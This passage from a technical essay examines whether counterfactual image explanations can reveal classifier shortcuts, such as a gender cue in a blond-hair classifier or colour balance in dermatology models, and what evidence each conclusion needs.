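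An accurate counterfactual for this network would change every pixel by about half a grey level, which looks just like an adversarial example. If the scanner's signature were a fine noise pattern, an explainer such as ACE might never show this shortcut, because the diffusion model it uses to filter out meaningless changes would remove the pattern too.

Staining in tissue images is easier to see but still hard to recognise as a shortcut. The colour changes across the whole image rather than in one object, and slides vary in colour anyway. A slightly pinker counterfactual could mean that the classifier is detecting which hospital the slide came from, or just that the generator reproduces colours imperfectly. Sixt and colleagues' participants faced the same problem with the faint change in the background.

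### What counterfactuals can add

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that a faint change needn't stay faint. The invertible network in Sixt and colleagues' study shows how an explainer can exaggerate it. The network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and its output f is a weighted sum of these, with weights w, plus a constant. Because the calculation also runs backwards, one can change the features and recover the corresponding picture:

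$$x' = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\right), \qquad f(x') = f(x) + \alpha \|w\|^2$$

A larger α moves the output further and usually makes the change easier to see. The search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, but an auditor can continue past it. One of Delzer and Bender's requirements for a good counterfactual is that its changes must not be too subtle.

In the scanner example, multiplying the difference by 20 would turn half a grey level into 10 levels, which a person could probably see, but the magnified noise pattern would still look like noise. Exaggeration also enlarges irrelevant changes, so it would have made the background in Sixt and colleagues' pictures more noticeable too.

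Counterfactuals can also show changes that a heatmap can't. A heatmap that highlights a whole animal doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture matters. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) make this argument for medical images, where the relevant information often lies in texture and structure. Sixt and colleagues' results give it some support. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in their pictures, and people recognised the use of colour much more often with counterfactuals (82.3%) than with highlighted regions (32.2%).

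The remaining part of the reply is that explainers can return several different counterfactuals, which gives an unexpected feature more chances to appear. Running the same explainer again may not be enough. Bender and colleagues measured diversity by generating two counterfactuals per image and comparing the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ in the image's attributes:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

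On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18 classifier, ACE, DiME and FastDiME scored between 0% and 1.8%, so their second counterfactual changed almost the same things as their first. SCE, which blocks the changes it has already used, scored 30.9%. If its first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the next has to change something else. For a hair-colour classifier trained on ordinary portraits, one of SCE's counterfactuals darkened the hair. Another altered features associated with gender, exposing a shortcut that the first alone would not have shown.

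It is less clear how much this helps. When Bender and colleagues switched off SCE's blocking on Square, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain from the repair fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. But Square has only one shortcut, so a diverse set of counterfactuals has little to reveal there. SCE also usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. On the tissue images, where SCE had its lowest gain in that paper, the teacher was an oracle that could recognise the hospital, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the staining.

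Some evidence comes from experts working with real data. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a procedure for finding the visual attributes that most affect a classifier's output and showing each one separately, increased or decreased. A panel of experts from several disciplines then proposes explanations, which may be social as well as biological. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had physicians describe the changes in counterfactual images in medical terms, and used the descriptions to audit five dermatology classifiers. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), published by the Allen School at DeGrave's own university, the method shows both which clinically significant factors the classifiers use and where they go wrong. Outside medicine, Baia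 and Cavallaro's *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) explains classifiers that predict whether a photograph is private, and reports that its written counterfactuals uncovered biases in the dataset.

These cases suggest that people can find features in counterfactuals that nobody planted. But the researchers had no complete list of the classifiers' shortcuts, so they couldn't count the ones they had missed. A study could measure how often people miss shortcuts by combining the designs of the two main user studies. It would hide a shortcut in some classifiers but not in others, show experts either counterfactuals or example images, and ask them to describe anything suspicious without giving them a list of features. If 30% found the shortcut from examples and 50% from counterfactuals, the study would need about 93 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant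 difference.

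## What a changed feature in a real image permits one to conclude

Bender and colleagues concluded that their classifier for blond hair, which they had trained on ordinary portraits, uses gender as a shortcut, because some of SCE's counterfactuals changed features that distinguish men from women. They may well be right, but the conclusion depends on five separate claims:

| Claim | In the blond example | Possible check on real data |
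| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision flipped | The output changed from "blond" to "not blond" | Run the classifier on the changed picture |
| The named feature caused the flip | The gender features did it, not a slight darkening of the hair that came with them | Edit one feature at a time |
| The classifier is the reason that the feature changed | The generator didn't add masculine features just because they often go with dark hair | Guide the same generator with a different classifier, or test real photographs of blond men |
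| The feature is illegitimate evidence for the label | Gender isn't part of what "blond" means | Domain knowledge |
| The pattern holds beyond this picture | The classifier treats many other portraits the same way | Count over many images |

The flip itself isn't in doubt. SCE flipped 91% of this classifier's decisions, and 97.8% of those flips also worked on an imitation of the classifier, so few of them were adversarial. But none of the other four claims follows from the flip, and the five positions differ mainly on which of those claims an auditor may assume.

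Supporters of planted tests could trust SCE here because it found the background on Square. People who rely on scores could cite the 97.8%. Advocates of named changes would ask for the effect of editing only the gender features, and those who judge explanations by repairs would ask for a gain from repairing the classifier. Bender and colleagues reported neither for this classifier. Sceptics could add that nobody discovered this shortcut from the pictures. Bender and colleagues mention in their later paper on repairing classifiers that several research groups had already used the link between blond hair and gender in CelebA as a benchmark.

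### Which change flipped the decision

*Explaining in Style* (2021) criticises earlier generative methods for changing all relevant attributes at once, which prevents anyone from analysing a classifier one attribute at a time. SCE tries to change as little as possible, and Bender and colleagues measured how well it succeeds:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

Here Δ lists how much an oracle model's output changed for each of CelebA's 40 attributes, and the average excludes the attribute that changed most. For the blond classifier, SCE had the highest sparsity of the four explainers, 79.3%, which means that the other 39 attributes changed about a fifth as much, on average, as the one that changed most. Together, these smaller changes add up to roughly eight times the largest one. This total somewhat overstates the problem, because attributes such as "male"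 and "no beard" overlap, but something other than the visible change could still have flipped the decision.

An invented example shows why this matters. An explainer takes a portrait of a blond woman, adds a beard and makes her hair slightly darker. Three classifiers give the original a score of +1.0 (positive means "blond") and the counterfactual a score of −0.3:

| Picture | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
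| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Beard only | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.35 |
| Darker hair only | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.35 |
| Both | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The beard hardly affects A's prediction, flips B's by itself, and flips C's only if the hair changes too. Someone who sees only the original and the final counterfactual can't tell the classifiers apart and will probably notice the beard first. The two pictures that each change only one feature reveal the difference.

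Parafita and Vitria (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, ask for this kind of comparison, including how a classifier's prediction for a woman's face would have changed "had there been a beard". Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, propose separate scores for whether an attribute is sufficient and whether it is necessary for a face classifier's output. Both scores are useful for Classifier C, because the beard isn't sufficient to flip its decision but is necessary for the flip in the counterfactual.

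Gender is hard to edit as a single feature because it involves the jaw, the beard, make-up and often the length of the hair. Editing all of these at once would leave the auditor with the original problem. Make-up is a better candidate for a single edit, and there is reason to suspect that a classifier for blond hair may rely on it. In the later paper, Bender and colleagues trained such a classifier on portraits in which they had strengthened the link between blond hair and gender. Its counterfactuals added or removed make-up before the repair and changed the hair colour afterwards.

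### Whether the generator added the feature

A generator learns which features tend to occur together. If a classifier responds only to hair colour, the search will push the generator towards darker hair, and the generator may also make the face more masculine because its training images included many dark-haired men. The picture would then show a change of gender that had no effect on the classifier's output.

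The combination of features in a counterfactual gives a first indication of whether a change came from the classifier or the generator. Bender and colleagues report that counterfactuals for blond women sometimes show blond men, whom the classifier no longer labels as blond. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a generator that only followed the correlations in its training data would tend to avoid them. This makes the classifier a more likely source of the masculine features. If the hair had darkened as well, the generator would explain them equally well.

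A more general check is to use the same generator to produce counterfactuals for a different classifier. Suppose gender features change in 40% of the counterfactuals for the blond classifier, and in 35% of those for a control classifier that judges hair colour from the hair alone. Most of the changes in the first set could then come from the generator, so an auditor can't conclude that gender matters for 40% of the blond classifier's decisions.

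The remaining difference of 5 percentage points may just be chance. With 100 portraits for each classifier and different portraits for the two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +18 points. With 1,000 each, it runs from about 1 to 9. Using the same 1,000 portraits for both classifiers is usually better, because it removes the variation between portraits. The results might look like this:

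| | Control: gender changed | Control: gender unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blond classifier: gender changed | 330 | 70 |
| Blond classifier: gender unchanged | 20 | 580 |

The interval is now about 3 to 7 points, so the blond classifier almost certainly has some influence on how often gender changes. But the table doesn't show that gender matters for only 5% of decisions. In the 330 portraits where gender changed for both classifiers, the generator might have made the change anyway, but the blond classifier might still have responded to it. To find out, the auditor could restore the original gender features in all 400 of the blond classifier's counterfactuals where gender changed. If the classifier then labelled 60 of these "blond" again, the gender change was necessary for the flip in 60 of 1,000 portraits.

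The choice of control classifier matters because a second blond classifier trained on the same portraits would probably use gender as well, which would hide the shortcut. An eyeglasses classifier would not lead the generator to change the hair, so it wouldn't show what the generator adds when the hair gets darker. A simple formula that averages the colour of the hair region might be the best control, because it tests for blond hair and cannot respond to make-up or a beard.

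Testing the classifier on real photographs avoids the generator. If the classifier uses gender, it should make more mistakes on blond men than on blond women. Suppose it recognises 90 of 100 blond women as blond but only 60 of 100 blond men. The 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. However, men also tend to have shorter hair, which gives the classifier less evidence of hair colour. If it also recognised only 60% of blond women with short hair, hair length would be a better explanation than gender.

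Some evidence of this kind exists for other classifiers of blond hair. The classifier in the later paper, with the strengthened link, averaged 72.7% accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender. If it was right on 95% of images in the two common combinations, it was right on only about half of those in the two rare ones. Cohen and colleagues' tests on images with a reversed link also suggest a gender shortcut. These results make such a shortcut plausible for the classifier that SCE explained, but they don't show how strong it was.

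### Whether the feature is legitimate evidence

A feature might be a good one to use even if the auditor has shown that it affects the classifier. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish "causal validity", which is whether changing a feature changes the model's prediction, from "causability", which is whether an explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. They note that a model can satisfy either without the other.

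One of the examples that Bender and colleagues use to illustrate their approach changes "blond" to "non-blond" by adding a beard. Using the beard as a sign of gender seems clearly wrong, since a blond man is as blond as a blond woman. But a dark beard is also evidence of a person's natural hair colour. Whether the classifier may use that evidence depends on whether "blond" refers only to the hair on the head. An auditor could add a blond beard and, separately, a dark beard to the same face. If only the dark one flips the decision, the classifier may be using the colour of the beard and not gender.

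The classifier's purpose also matters, as it did with the birds and their habitats. Gender is a reasonable clue for guessing the hair colour of people wearing hats, as long as those people are similar to the ones in the data. Delzer and Bender are appropriately cautious when they write that a change to a non-causal feature "might indicate" a shortcut.

### Counting over many images

One portrait can't show how often a classifier uses a feature. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, propose a way to count. A segmentation model divides each image into regions and names them, for example "rock" or "tree". A program then edits one region at a time, by blurring it, changing its colour or replacing it with generated content, and runs the classifier again. For each name, a Counterfactual Frequency table gives the number of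 edits that changed the decision:

$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m_x} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{label}(S_x^j) = l \;\text{ and }\; g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\right]$$

In this formula, S_x^j is region j of image i_x, l is the name, c_x is the classifier's original decision, and g is its decision after the edit. Because the program edits only one region at a time, the table also helps show which change caused the flip.

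Hinns and Martens tried this on a classifier for six kinds of action. All the training photographs of climbing showed rock walls, and blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the counterfactuals for this class, followed by trees with 11.7%. In the test images, the climbers were on artificial indoor walls, and the other actions also had different surroundings. The classifier was right on 99.4% of the training images but only 21.4% of the test images. This drop supports the suspicion that the classifier relied on backgrounds, and does so independently of the counterfactuals, although ordinary overfitting could account for part of it.

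The counts can be misleading if some regions are more common than others. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a dataset of horses and zebras, so about 5% of all images had one. They then expressed the counts in two ways:

| Region | Flips as a share of all images | Flips as a share of images where the program found the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
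| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | At most 1% | 23.8% |
| Rock | At most 1% | 21.7% |

The watermark had the smallest share of all images among the seven regions that exceeded 1%, but it ranked first when only the images containing each region were counted. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut should therefore count only the images that contain the region.

However, even then the watermark barely stands out from the banner and the rock, so someone who didn't know which was planted would have had little reason to choose it. The figure for banners could also come from very few images, since the cut-off for this list was 20. Five flips in 21 images would give 23.8%, with a confidence interval from about 11% to 45%. A column for a control classifier, trained on the same photographs without watermarks, would help. If removing the watermark rarely flipped the control's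 decisions but removing a banner flipped them as often as before, the planted correlation would probably explain the watermark's effect but not the banner's.

The changes of decision in such a table are real, but the image editor can also change things it wasn't meant to. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, the decision changed for about 70% of the water regions. In one edited picture, the generative model had also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text to the grass. Blurring has a similar problem, because it removes texture as well as the object.

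For the blond classifier, a table of this kind could list hair, lips and chins, but not gender, because gender is not a region of the picture. Someone has to describe changes that spread across the whole picture before they can be counted.

### An audit of dermatology classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to do this in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The audit covered five dermatology classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. It provided good evidence for all five claims for one feature, the colour balance of the image, but the evidence for most other features is less complete.

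According to the preprint of the study, two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps. For each reference image, a generator produced one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier had labelled them. The reference images were 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. The dermatologists first described the differences in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues then turned these descriptions into a list to speed up the rest of the work, but the dermatologists could still add to it.

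The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also use as a warning sign. But the skin around the lesion often differed too, for example in its hair, texture, brown spots or pinkness.

**Flip.** DeGrave and colleagues kept only pairs for which the classifier's two outputs lay on opposite sides of its decision threshold.

The researchers could test whether pinkness itself affects the classifiers' outputs, because a formula can shift an image's colours without changing anything else. They did this for all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. The results matched what the counterfactuals had suggested. For example, making images pinker shifted the classifier DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and those of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant. The researchers say that no existing technique could reliably edit most of the other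 attributes one at a time.

The audit had several safeguards against misleading changes introduced by the generator. The dermatologists compared two generated images, so anything the generator does to every image would appear in both. An earlier version of the method pushed each counterfactual to resemble real images with the desired prediction, which could add features that the classifier ignored. DeGrave and colleagues corrected this by requiring only that a counterfactual look like some real image, whatever the classifier predicted for it. When they retrained generators from scratch, the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions.

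The opposite results for DeepDerm and Scanoma also suggest that the generator hadn't simply learned to associate pink skin with melanoma, because it should then have changed the colour in the same direction for both. The test with shifted colours didn't use a generator, so such an association couldn't have affected its results.

These safeguards don't completely separate features that usually occur together, since a generator designed to make realistic images can still produce common combinations more often. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the darker skin that often appeared in malignant versions. It could reflect the patient's skin tone or the lighting, and the counterfactuals don't show which. Either would be a concern, because the classifiers might then work less well for patients with dark skin.

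To judge whether the attributes were legitimate, the researchers compared them with the medical literature and the dermatologists' own judgement. They considered the dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable. Even with experts, it was hard to say whether some other features were shortcuts. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline includes them. Hair may show where on the body the lesion is.

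The dermatologists saw hundreds of pairs per classifier from two sources. But DeGrave and colleagues included an image only if its counterfactuals for all five classifiers passed the quality checks, so the percentages may not hold for all images. The percentages also don't measure how strongly a classifier responds. Pinkness differed most often for a classifier modelled on the winner of a melanoma competition, in 42% of pairs on the dermoscopic images. But in the test with shifted colours, DeepDerm's output changed the most, by 0.17.

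The audit is much stronger evidence than the blond example because the researchers tested an interpretation that came from the pictures. The dermatologists didn't have to suspect colour balance beforehand, which is the main advantage of explanations. Once they had noticed it, the team could check it without the explainer, which is the main advantage of named changes.

### When the explanations show nothing suspicious

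An auditor may also look through a set of counterfactuals and find no sign of a shortcut. How reassuring this is depends on how often the shortcut would appear if the classifier used it. Suppose that it would appear in 5% of explanations, independently of one another. The probability that n explanations are all clean is

$$P(\text{all clean}) = (1 - 0.05)^n$$

For 30 explanations this is 0.21, so the auditor would miss the shortcut about one time in five. It takes 59 clean explanations to bring the probability down to 0.05. For other frequencies, the number changes as follows:

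| Share of explanations that would show the shortcut | Clean explanations needed to reach 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| 24.5% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1.2% | 249 |

The highest and lowest shares are both for the watermark in the horse pictures. An auditor who picked images at random would need 249 clean explanations, while one who picked only images with a watermark would need 11. Deliberately choosing unusual images is therefore much more efficient, but the auditor needs some idea of what might be unusual about them. An auditor can at least cover different hospitals, cameras or time periods. If all the images come from one hospital, they aren't independent, and even 249 of them may reveal little about other hospitals.

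The calculation also assumes that the auditor always recognises the shortcut. If the auditor notices it only half the time, a shortcut that appears in 5% of explanations is as hard to find as one that appears in 2.5% and is always noticed, so the number of explanations needed rises from 59 to 119. The user studies suggest that this is a realistic concern for faint changes.

Failed searches can also hide a shortcut. ACE found a flip for only 51% of the portraits it tried on the blond classifier, so an auditor would need about 116 portraits to get 59 explanations. The auditor couldn't count the other 57 as free of the shortcut, because nobody knows what a successful search would have changed. If the shortcut matters mainly in those portraits, the auditor will miss it.

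More explanations don't help if the explainer can't show the feature, as with DiME and the background on Square, because the probability of a clean result is then close to 1 for any number of images.

An auditor usually can't rule out this kind of blindness, and even a small chance of it limits what clean results can show. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the classifier uses a shortcut, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the explainer is blind to it. If the classifier uses the shortcut and the explainer isn't blind to it, the shortcut would appear in 5% of explanations. After 59 clean explanations, the probability that the classifier uses the shortcut falls from 50% to about 19%. More clean explanations can't lower it below about 17%, because a blind explainer would produce them too.

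To lower that limit, the auditor has to test the explainer itself, for example with a similar planted shortcut. For the blond classifier, this could mean training another classifier on portraits in which hair colour and make-up are more strongly linked. If that classifier used make-up but the explainer never changed it, finding no make-up changes for the original classifier would not be evidence that it ignores make-up. If the explainer did change make-up, the same finding would be more reassuring, but it would not necessarily rule out reliance on a faint camera pattern that the generator might remove.
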